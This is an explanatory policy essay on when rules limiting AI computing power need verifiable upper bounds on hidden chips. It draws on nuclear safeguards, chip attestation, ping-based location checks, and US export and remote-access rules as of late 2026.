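# Which Rules on AI Computing Power Need an Upper Bound on Cluster Size

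## What an upper bound on AI compute is

Companies train and run advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised processors, and governments have begun to regulate AI by regulating those processors. Export laws already restrict who may buy them. Some researchers and campaigners want to go further, with treaties that would limit how many processors a country may hold or how much computing may go into a single model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that computing power ("compute") is easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute is physical and measurable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

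Such a rule usually needs a verifier, a body that checks compliance. The verifier may be a regulator, a treaty organisation or another state, and the company or state it checks is the inspected party. For some rules, the verifier needs only positive proof, which is evidence that a known chip, site or workload has a stated property. Other rules need an upper bound, which is assurance that the compute an actor has or has used, including any hidden compute, does not exceed a stated amount. No amount of positive proof can establish an upper bound, because it covers only the chips, sites and workloads the verifier knows about.

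### Chips and units

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how AI agreements could be enforced, equates a site that draws 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a count by the research group Epoch AI.

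FLOP meas the total number of arithmetic operations in a piece of work, while FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. An H100's peak speed is roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so 1,000 of them running at that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would do about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 would do the same amount in ten days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so their totals are lower.

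### What a signed report proves

Attestation is a signed report from a chip or other device about its identity, location, settings or workload, which an outsider can check. On the H100, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it uses cryptographic keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can then issue a report for a secured part of the server's main processor to verify. A valid signature on the report shows that a particular genuine chip produced it and that nobody altered it on the way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that would sign their own readings, though those readings could not establish what the chips were computing. Attestation depends on the keys staying secret and on tampering leaving traces. In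 *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see reasons to expect that attackers could defeat current implementations.

Suppose, though, that attestation works perfectly. A company has 1,000 chips in a data centre, each chip signs a report with its own key, and the verifier confirms 1,000 distinct signatures. The verifier now knows that the company has at least 1,000 chips. But the company could also have one more chip, or 50,000 more, in a warehouse that it has never connected to the verifier's system. The verifier would receive the same 1,000 reports, so it could not tell from them whether the extra chips exist.

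Let N be the number of chips the company really has, A the number that attest and H the number that are hidden, so that N = A + H. Attestation establishes A, and therefore that N is at least A. An upper bound on N requires an upper bound on H, which better cryptography cannot provide because hidden chips send no reports. Other evidence might provide one. Suppose 1,000 chips attest and sales records show that the manufacturer sold the company 1,200. If no one else could have supplied any, the company has at most 1,200 chips, of which at most 200 are hidden. The upper bound comes from the sales records and the assumption about other suppliers, while the signatures establish that 1,000 of the 1,200 chips are not hidden.

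### Three meanings of "cluster size"

People use "cluster size" for three different quantities, and an upper bound on one is not necessarily an upper bound on the others. For example, a company might have ten separate sites of 1,000 H100s each.

The company's largest connected cluster has 1,000 chips. Rules that make owners register, report or license any installation above a certain size use this number. A compute cap instead limits the total AI computing capacity an actor may own or operate, which for this company is 10,000 chips. In 100 days, those chips can perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, but a training-run limit counts only the operations that go into one model. The company would therefore satisfy a rule against unlicensed clusters of more than 5,000 chips but break a cap of 5,000 chips. Whether it broke a training-run limit of 10^25 FLOP would depend on how many operations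 it used to train a single model.

Total stock is the most useful of the three to bound, because no cluster can be larger than the stock it belongs to, and no actor can do more operations than its stock allows in the time available. The stock must include rented chips as well as owned ones. A bound on stock limits operations only over a stated period. For example, a hidden stock of 1,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP if it ran at full speed for a little over three years.

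An upper bound on the size of each hidden site does not give an upper bound on total hidden compute. A verifier that has ruled out any hidden site above 1,000 chips has not ruled out ten hidden sites of 900. This matters because training a large model may not require one connected site. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, though they also cite early demonstrations. Baker and colleagues deal with the problem by defining a large-scale cluster as any collection of chips under a single entity's control with the power of thousands of high-end chips, even if they sit in many places. They concede that this usage is unconventional. Anyone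 drafting a rule has to choose between limiting connected clusters and limiting everything one actor controls, because the two limits call for different searches.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors faced a problem like that of the silent chip long before AI, and writers on AI verification have borrowed from them. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. According to IAEA training slides, verifying correctness provides assurance that a state has not diverted its declared material, and verifying completeness provides assurance that it has no undeclared material.

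The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes item-specific agreements, which apply only to listed nuclear materials, equipment and facilities, from comprehensive agreements, which apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors look for diversion of the listed material and misuse of the listed items. Under a comprehensive agreement, they must also look for undeclared material and activities "in the State as a whole". An export licence for a batch of AI chips resembles an item-specific agreement, while a national compute cap resembles a comprehensive one.

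Completeness has been much harder to verify than correctness. Comprehensive agreements covered undeclared material from the beginning, but the inspection system used until the early 1990s had limited ability to deal with it, according to an IAEA Bulletin article. In 1991, the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme in Iraq (US Department of Energy timeline, 2021). From 1992 onwards, the agency's board reaffirmed in several decisions that inspections must provide assurance that declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a report by the IAEA Director General. In 1997, the board approved a model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

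During 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. In a 2026 statement, the EU again counted 75 states with the fuller finding and said evaluation was still under way for 63. An unfinished evaluation does not mean the IAEA suspects a state of wrongdoing, and some of these states adopted the protocol only recently. Even so, it clearly takes a long time to establish that a state has no undeclared material, and the IAEA has rights of access that no AI agreement yet grants.

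### Four checks

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. In their scheme, organisations declare the large clusters they own and the work they do on them, using technology that keeps the details confidential. A verifier then makes four checks.

| Check | What the verifier confirms | A breach it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared workloads are accurate | A company declares one training run and carries out another |
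| 1B | Declared workloads have the required properties | A company openly declares the use of a model that lacks a required approval |
| 2A | Known clusters are fully accounted for | A declared data centre also does undeclared training |
| 2B | No hidden clusters exist | A state builds a data centre and does not declare it |

Check 1A tests correctness, and 2A and 2B together test completeness. Check 1B tests whether the declared use complies with the rule, since a truthful declaration can still describe something the rule forbids. Together the four checks cover every case, so if all of them succeed, no large-scale use of compute can have broken the rule. The paper uses "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, so 2B needs to rule out large hidden clusters, including any inside a known data centre, but not every stray chip.

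Checks 2A and 2B both concern things that should not exist, but only 2A has a natural limit. A known cluster of 1,000 H100s can do at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If the verifier has confirmed declared workloads of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, at most 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained. This method is called compute accounting, and in practice it uses a less exact estimate of what the hardware can actually achieve. The verifier has no such starting figure for 2B because it does not know what hidden hardware there might be.

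Progress on the known clusters therefore does not advance 2B. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to gather evidence of what a cluster has done from the traffic between the data centre and the outside world, but places the prevention of undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope. Even a perfect record of that traffic would not show a second cluster on a different connection.

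This matters because a cheat will choose whichever route carries the least risk of detection. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check. They add that small breaches can be combined. Suppose a rule tolerates undeclared work equal to the output of 10,000 chips, and the verifier applies the same tolerance to 2A and to 2B. A party could take 6,000 chips' worth from known clusters and 6,000 from a hidden one, pass both checks and still exceed the limit. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall figure. Similarly, an upper bound on operations is the sum of the declared total, the most that could have escaped the accounts of known clusters, and the most that hidden clusters could have done.

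### Why the burden of proof is heavier for negative claims

The difficulty with 2B also arises for things other than chips. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof, in which showing that something exists is often straightforward and showing that it does not is much harder. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks the capability, it may have to supply a great deal of varied evidence, none of it decisive. Similarly, a state can give a credible account of what one research team does, but can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere. It can publish its laws and point to cases of enforcement without showing that it is not secretly breaking them.

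Despite this asymmetry, a verifier can usually support a negative claim, though not with certainty. The IAEA accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and aims for "credible assurances", and Baker and colleagues allow that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence. An upper bound is therefore best read as a number with a degree of confidence, and a rule that states only the number is incomplete.

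Harack and colleagues identify three ways verifiers cope. Verifiers build the process around declarations, which are limited in number and make concrete claims that an inspector can test. They also search for omissions and inconsistencies, which may expose a hidden site and may deter a party from building one. Finally, they rely on the finite supply of inputs such as compute, since every chip accounted for in permitted work leaves fewer chips for prohibited work.

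That last method is the most promising for an upper bound because it estimates unknown compute by subtracting known compute from the total, rather than by searching for it. At present the remainder is large. According to figures in Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown holders. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location and use may not be.

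The subtraction can also start from the wrong total, because a state might manufacture chips in secret. Harack and colleagues raise this objection and reply that money and skilled people are finite. The more of them a country visibly commits to known chip production, the less it has left for a secret programme, which permits a rough estimate of how far off the total could be. This argument works to some extent against a secret chip industry, but much less against a small leak from a known factory, which would hardly show in a country's spending or workforce but could still fill a cluster of several thousand chips.

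## How to tell whether a rule needs an upper bound

Many rules on AI chips have nothing to do with the total number of chips. A verifier who hunts for hidden clusters to enforce one of them will spend a lot of money on a matter that has no bearing on compliance. Three questions help to identify the rules that do need an upper bound:

1. The wording question: suppose every declared chip behaves perfectly, and a large hidden cluster also exists. Does the hidden cluster break the rule?
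2. The purpose question: if it does not break the rule, does it defeat the rule's purpose?
3. The range question: what does the word "no" in the rule cover? It could be one chip, a known list of chips, one site, one company, one state or the world.

If the hidden cluster breaks the rule, a verifier cannot establish compliance without an upper bound. If it only defeats the rule's purpose, the verifier can establish compliance without one, but the government that made the rule may still want an upper bound to find out whether the rule is working. The range determines how much the upper bound has to cover, and therefore how hard it is to get.

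The imaginary cluster should be as hard for the rule to deal with as possible. It should be big enough to matter, and the drafter should try it in several places, including inside a declared building. It should also be in use, because some rules forbid only certain uses of a cluster and not the cluster itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as separate violations. A hidden data centre is a violation even while it stands idle, but unauthorised training begins only when someone starts a run. A verifier who cannot find the cluster cannot tell whether it is idle, so it is safer to assume that it is in use.

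Nuclear inspections provide examples of both answers to the wording question. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, yet the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful activities in 2024. Its agreements with those three states cover only listed items, so a weapons programme that uses none of them does not break the agreement. Iraq's covert programme, by contrast, was a breach because Iraq had a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA at the time.

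### Three invented rules

Suppose the hidden cluster has 20,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it would do 10^26 FLOP in just under five months.

The first example is an export rule requiring 5,000 exported chips to stay in country X. The hidden cluster does not break this rule, wherever it is, provided it contains none of the 5,000. The verifier has a list of the chips, so if one stops reporting, the verifier knows which one and can demand to see it. Whether the hidden cluster defeats the rule's purpose depends on what the exporting state wanted. The state has succeeded if it wanted to keep these particular chips away from a rival, but 20,000 smuggled chips in the rival's territory may well defeat its aim if it wanted to stop the rival from training large models.

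Suppose a company adopts the rule "this company trains no model above 10^26 FLOP in its registered data centres". Training such a model on a hidden cluster would break the rule if the cluster were in a locked room of a registered data centre, but not if it were in an unregistered warehouse across town. The rule therefore needs an upper bound on cluster size only inside the registered buildings.

The wording also leaves unclear whether operations outside registered sites count. Suppose the company does 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a training run in a registered data centre and another 6 × 10^25 in the warehouse. If the rule counts only operations inside registered sites, the company has complied. If it counts all of a model's training whenever any of it happens at a registered site, the company has broken the rule, and the verifier could discover this only by learning about compute elsewhere. The same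 problem arises when a company brings in a model it has half-trained at another site. A drafter who wants to avoid a search for hidden clusters should state that only operations inside registered sites count.

That drafting choice makes the rule easy to evade, and how much this matters depends on the regulator's aim. A single hidden cluster defeats a rule meant to stop the company from building such a model at all. The warehouse is irrelevant, though, if the regulator only wants to keep such training out of data centres that receive subsidised electricity.

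The last rule, "nobody in state Y trains a model above 10^26 FLOP", is a state rule. A hidden cluster anywhere in Y can break it, so the verifier needs an upper bound. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out a procedure for checking this kind of limit. The verifier locates the AI compute, excludes facilities that could not support a large run, and then checks that the remaining facilities are not carrying one out. This procedure depends on the initial search, because the verifier cannot check a facility it has not located. Excluding small facilities is also risky. Scher and Thiergart expect that under a ban, cheats would spread a run across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so the verifier may have to monitor quite small data centres.

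Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide enforcement into stopping violations at monitored facilities, making sure new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. The company rule mostly requires monitoring known facilities, while the state rule requires all three. The drafter of the state rule must also decide whether "in state Y" describes the people or the chips. If it describes the people, an engineer in Y can break the rule by renting a cluster abroad, so searching Y's territory will not be enough.

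### Why a wider "no" is harder to prove

Any evidence that a state contains no hidden cluster is also evidence that each site in it contains none, but the reverse does not hold. Widening a claim can therefore never make it easier to prove. Small doubts about each site also add up. Suppose inspectors are 99% sure that each site they have searched is clean, and their errors are independent. They can be about 95% sure that five such sites are all clean, but only about 60% sure that 50 are.

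The evidence also gets worse as the range widens. For one chip, the verifier needs to see either a trustworthy signed report or the chip itself. A list of chips multiplies the work, and the verifier must also make sure nobody counts a chip twice, but the list is finite and inspectors can check a random sample of it.

A claim about a whole site also covers chips that are on no list, but the site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. Running 10,000 H100s takes roughly 10 megawatts, so a building with a 10-megawatt supply cannot run many more than 10,000 of them, including any in locked rooms.

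A company has no such physical boundary. It can rent chips from a cloud provider, own them through a subsidiary or pay a contractor to do the training. The verifier has to work out which sites count as the company's before searching them, partly from contracts and accounts. Baker and colleagues class financial audits as only a supplementary method because a cheat could forge the documents.

A verifier inspecting a state has to deal with many companies, the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the government under inspection controls access to all of them. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information that would prove compliance may also make a state easier to attack. A military that regards its chips as part of its strength will not want inspectors to know where they all are. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because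 he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. A state may therefore refuse access to a site for reasons unrelated to cheating, so the verifier cannot fairly treat the missing evidence as proof of a violation.

A worldwide rule must also cover states that never joined the agreement. One advantage is that no chips can arrive from outside, so the number ever manufactured limits how many anyone can be hiding. This limit also applies to each state, but it is loose. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and a cluster built from a small fraction of them could do 10^26 FLOP.

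The IAEA's findings for 2024 show the same pattern. Three states have agreements covering specific items, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states offer selected facilities for inspection. The IAEA reached a favourable conclusion for all eight, but only about those items and facilities. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol, its conclusion covered only declared material. Only 75 states received the fuller finding, which also covers undeclared material.

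### Which checks each rule needs

Baker and colleagues designed their four checks (1A for accurate declarations, 1B for required properties, 2A for known clusters, 2B for hidden ones) to cover any rule on large-scale use of AI compute. In an appendix, they work out which narrower rules need less checking.

| Type of rule | What the verifier must do | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rule: an actor must run a certain workload | Complete 1A | 1B, 2A and 2B |
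| Ownership cap | Collect declarations of ownership, then complete 2B | All checks on use |
| Ban on certain kinds of AI development | Establish how much compute went into development, then verify that share | The accuracy of claims about other uses |
| Ban on certain kinds of AI deployment | Establish how much compute went into deployment, then verify that share | The accuracy of claims about other uses |

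The paper's example of a positive rule is a requirement that an AI company run the model it claims to run, instead of a cheaper one. A hidden cluster has no effect on whether the company complies.

To check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of development, the verifier needs only a reliable way to separate development from everything else, and does not have to confirm what every deployed model is doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify workloads in a way the verifier can confirm, or that chips could sit in "fixed sets" that are impractical for training. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement in which, for example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to anything else. The slow connection can carry text out but not the data that a large distributed training run needs to exchange. A ban that covers a whole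 state still requires 2B, because undeclared chips would not appear in either category.

Some rules are worded positively but require that something not exist. Baker and colleagues list two possible rules on sharing AI models between countries. One would require a developer to share access to a specific model, and the verifier could check that the outputs come from that model. The other would require the developer to share its best models, which means it must not be keeping back a better one that it trained on a hidden cluster. "Disclose all frontier models" has the same problem, since it amounts to "have no undisclosed frontier model". A drafter should therefore look for "all", "only", "best" and "most" as well as "no".

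The claim that an ownership cap needs only 2B is correct if 2B is read broadly enough. Suppose a company subject to a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents declares a building with 8,000 H100s, but the building contains 12,000. A search for secret data centres would find nothing, because there aren't any. Check 2A would not help either, because it concerns what declared clusters are doing, and enforcing a cap does not require checking use. Someone has to count the chips in the building. Baker and colleagues allow for this by splitting 2B into hidden clusters within known data centres and hidden clusters that stand alone. A cap needs both parts, and a treaty that mentions only "undeclared facilities" would not cover the 4,000 undeclared chips.

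Inspectors have some ways to find such chips. They can visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests combining measurements from the electricity grid with power monitoring inside declared facilities, which could tightly limit how much power an operator diverts to a "hidden island" of chips. The paper leaves that combination to future work. It would detect only chips that are running, while a cap on ownership also counts chips still in crates.

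The mapping also relies on correct declarations of ownership. If the company's 8,000 declared chips are really a newer model, twice as fast as the H100, it has 16,000 H100-equivalents and has broken the cap without hiding any chips. Check 1A would not catch this, since it applies to declared uses. The practical remedy is attestation or inspection of the declared chips, even if one calls the extra speed undeclared compute and assigns it to 2B. So a cap needs some positive proof in addition to its upper bound.

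The export rule has no row in the table because it concerns where chips are, not what they compute. It is closest to a positive rule, as the verifier only has to check known objects. The company rule needs 1A, 1B and 2A at the registered sites, plus the part of 2B that deals with hidden clusters inside known data centres. The state rule bans a kind of development and needs all of 2B.

### Whether every rule depends on hidden compute

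One could object that the distinction between a rule's wording and its purpose is legalistic, and that every rule needs an upper bound because a hidden cluster defeats the purpose of every rule. Governments usually care where 5,000 chips are because they care what a rival can train, and any rival with enough hidden chips can train what it likes. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if hidden facilities cannot be found, a regime monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show".

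This objection is mistaken because complying with a rule is different from achieving the rule's aim. An importer that keeps its 5,000 chips in country X has complied, and it would be unfair to revoke its licence because a smuggler supplied someone else. The government that made the rule must judge whether it has achieved its aim, and hidden compute is only part of that judgement. If better algorithms let developers build the model the rule is meant to prevent with 10^25 FLOP, a limit of 10^26 will fail even if everyone obeys it and the verifier has found every chip in the world. Baker and colleagues also treat verifying a technical rule and deciding whether it serves the policy goal as separate problems.

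Most rules' purposes depend on hidden compute to some extent, but the extent varies enormously. If the export rule keeps 5,000 H100s from a rival that has no others, it denies the rival its entire supply. If the rival already has 20,000 hidden H100s running at 40% of peak speed, the rule lengthens a 10^26 FLOP training run from about 116 days to 145, a smaller but real benefit. If the rival has a million, the delay is about 20 minutes, and the rule has almost no effect on what the rival can train. In all three cases, the verifier has the same evidence and finds that the importer complied.

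Hidden clusters matter much less for other purposes. A rule that makes companies test the models they offer to the public protects the users of those models whether or not a hidden cluster exists. At the other extreme, if a single model above 10^26 FLOP would be a disaster, one hidden run defeats the purpose of the state rule even if everyone else complies. The company rule is the easiest of the three to misjudge. A regulator can verify it by checking only the registered buildings, but if the aim is to stop the company from building such a model, a finding of compliance gives little assurance that the company hasn't built one. The regulator should then either widen the rule and accept the burden of an upper bound, or admit that the rule has a more modest aim.

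States have long made judgements of this kind. According to Harack and colleagues, states spent decades solving the problem of verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

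## Location and export rules

A licence to export AI chips, like the hypothetical rule for country X, covers a known list of chips, so positive proof about each chip is enough to check compliance. The list comes from the seller, which knows the serial number of every chip it shipped, who bought it and where the buyer promised to install it. If a listed chip stops reporting, a check against the list shows that its report is missing.

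A sales list records where chips went first, which may not be where they are now. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, said that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes one remedy, a central registry of each chip's identifier, buyer and place of deployment. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, adds that a single body should know the intended location of every chip, however many times it changes hands. Otherwise a chip could leave one owner's list without appearing on the next owner's.

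Even a crude list of chips can reveal a large shortfall. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which left some 50,000 unaccounted for. These figures don't show where the missing processors went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

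### How a location check works

The obvious way to locate a chip is GPS, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS position, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS and CSET both prefer to time the chip's replies to a message, or "ping":

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
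3. The landmark checks the signature against the registry and notes how long the reply took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance between the landmark and the chip.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark in Singapore 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its request, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A cautious verifier would allow for radio links, in which signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and use 1,500 km instead. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland.

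A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, because its owner cannot make a reply travel faster than light. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy. IAPS puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. That is often enough to show that a chip is outside China, but not which building it is in, and near the border it may not show either. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary network delays can be that long.

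A chip's key must also stay inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, a small device in Singapore can use it to reply in place of a processor in Shenzhen. The landmark must query the chip repeatedly, because each reply is evidence of the chip's location only at that moment. A lasting change in the usual reply time may mean that someone has moved the chip or that the data centre has changed its network connection.

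IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a more recent and less favorable assessment, CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and finds that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET expects timed replies to produce leads that inspectors would follow up in person.

### Ten thousand chips and 300 missing replies

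Suppose a licence allows 10,000 H100s to go to data centres in Malaysia. On the day of the check, 9,700 of them respond to a nearby landmark quickly enough to rule out their being in China. If the keys are secure, at most 300 of the licensed chips can be in China. The verifier can get this upper bound by subtraction because the list of licensed chips is complete. The bound does not cover chips smuggled from other shipments.

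The other 300 could be switched off, broken, in storage or behind a failed network connection, or they could be running in Shenzhen with no link to the outside world. The verifier cannot conclude either that they were smuggled or that they are still in Malaysia. The pattern in which the chips stopped responding may help. Failures scattered over many racks and months look like ordinary breakdowns, while 300 chips from one delivery that all stop responding on the same day look more like a resale.

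The verifier next asks the owner to reconnect the silent chips or produce them. Suppose 250 of the 300 start responding again, and inspectors visit and match 42 broken or stored chips to their serial numbers. That leaves eight that the owner cannot produce. The verifier then knows that at most eight of the 10,000 chips were diverted, and has their serial numbers to look for elsewhere. If visiting all the silent chips would cost too much, inspectors can check a random sample. If 30 of the 300 were gone, a random sample of 30 serial numbers would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The inspectors must choose the sample, since an owner would choose chips it can produce.

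A licence can specify in advance how to treat chips that don't respond to location checks. If it only forbids moving the chips to China, eight missing chips are grounds for suspicion but not proof of a breach. If it also requires the owner to account for any unresponsive chip within 30 days, an owner who fails to do so breaches the licence wherever the chips are, and the verifier does not have to prove smuggling. IAPS suggests further consequences, such as slowing or disabling a chip whose location nobody can confirm, but the chip would need extra control features.

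The worst case for this one licence is mild, because 300 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 26 years to do 10^26 FLOP. The same response rate would be much less reassuring across the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, because the 3% without a response would be about 606,000 chips.

### US requirements in December 2026

No US statute yet requires location verification for exported AI chips, but the Chip Security Act would. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had been illegally diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia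 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could consist of inspections, written statements from companies or timed replies.

Under any of these options, a company could show compliance with the act chip by chip, without anyone knowing the total number of chips in the world. The options differ a good deal in strength, and a written statement is only as reliable as the company that signs it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to rearrange the evidence. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise. The wording also attaches the duty to exports and transfers, so a chip already abroad would apparently stay off the list until it next changed hands.

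People disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

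The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law soon is the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a set of bills that would tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Negotiators had not yet settled the final text. A seller can show that it complies with a sales restriction one transaction at a time, so these provisions would not need a total across providers either.

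### The remote-access rule

A chip can stay exactly where its licence requires and still be used by a company that could not lawfully import it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be serving a US company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China without its location changing. Such use was legal for years. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided through the cloud.

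BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. If a data centre starts supplying such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

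Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres, which are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

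To comply, operators therefore need a total for each data centre or linked group, but not for all providers together. Suppose 20 unconnected data centres each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company. None exceeds the threshold, yet the company has 14,000 H100s, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in about seven months at 40% of peak speed. The sites might count as linked and need a licence if the company connected them to train one model, but probably not if it used them separately to run finished models. An operator that knows only its own customers may not be able to tell which the company is doing.

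Chip locations do little to help establish these totals. The verifier needs customer contracts, records of use and a reliable account of who owns each customer. BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, because a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. To check a claim to that exception, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

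All of this is positive proof about a known data centre. But an undeclared data centre full of US chips could also break the rule by supplying Chinese companies without a licence. BIS can therefore confirm that a particular operator has complied, but not that nobody is in breach. To confirm that, it would need an upper bound on the computing power supplied by data centres it does not know about.

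Another, simpler part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if certain reports are made. Inspectors can check compliance shipment by shipment.

### How much compute China has

Export controls are meant to limit what a rival can do with its total compute, which is different from what any licence requires. BIS says the November rule should undermine covered companies' ability to train advanced models. To judge whether controls are achieving this, a government has to estimate how many chips those companies obtained despite them.

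There is plenty of evidence of smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. However, identifying a route does not establish the maximum number of chips that could be moving along it.

Epoch AI tried to estimate this smuggling at both ends, where chips leave the legitimate supply chain and where they reach users in China. For the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two account for nearly 90% of that. One involves Megaspeed. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch AI then adjusted the figures down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected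 smuggling.

The upward adjustment rests on a guess about how much diversion is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 100,000 smuggled chips were detected, the total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. The export-side estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

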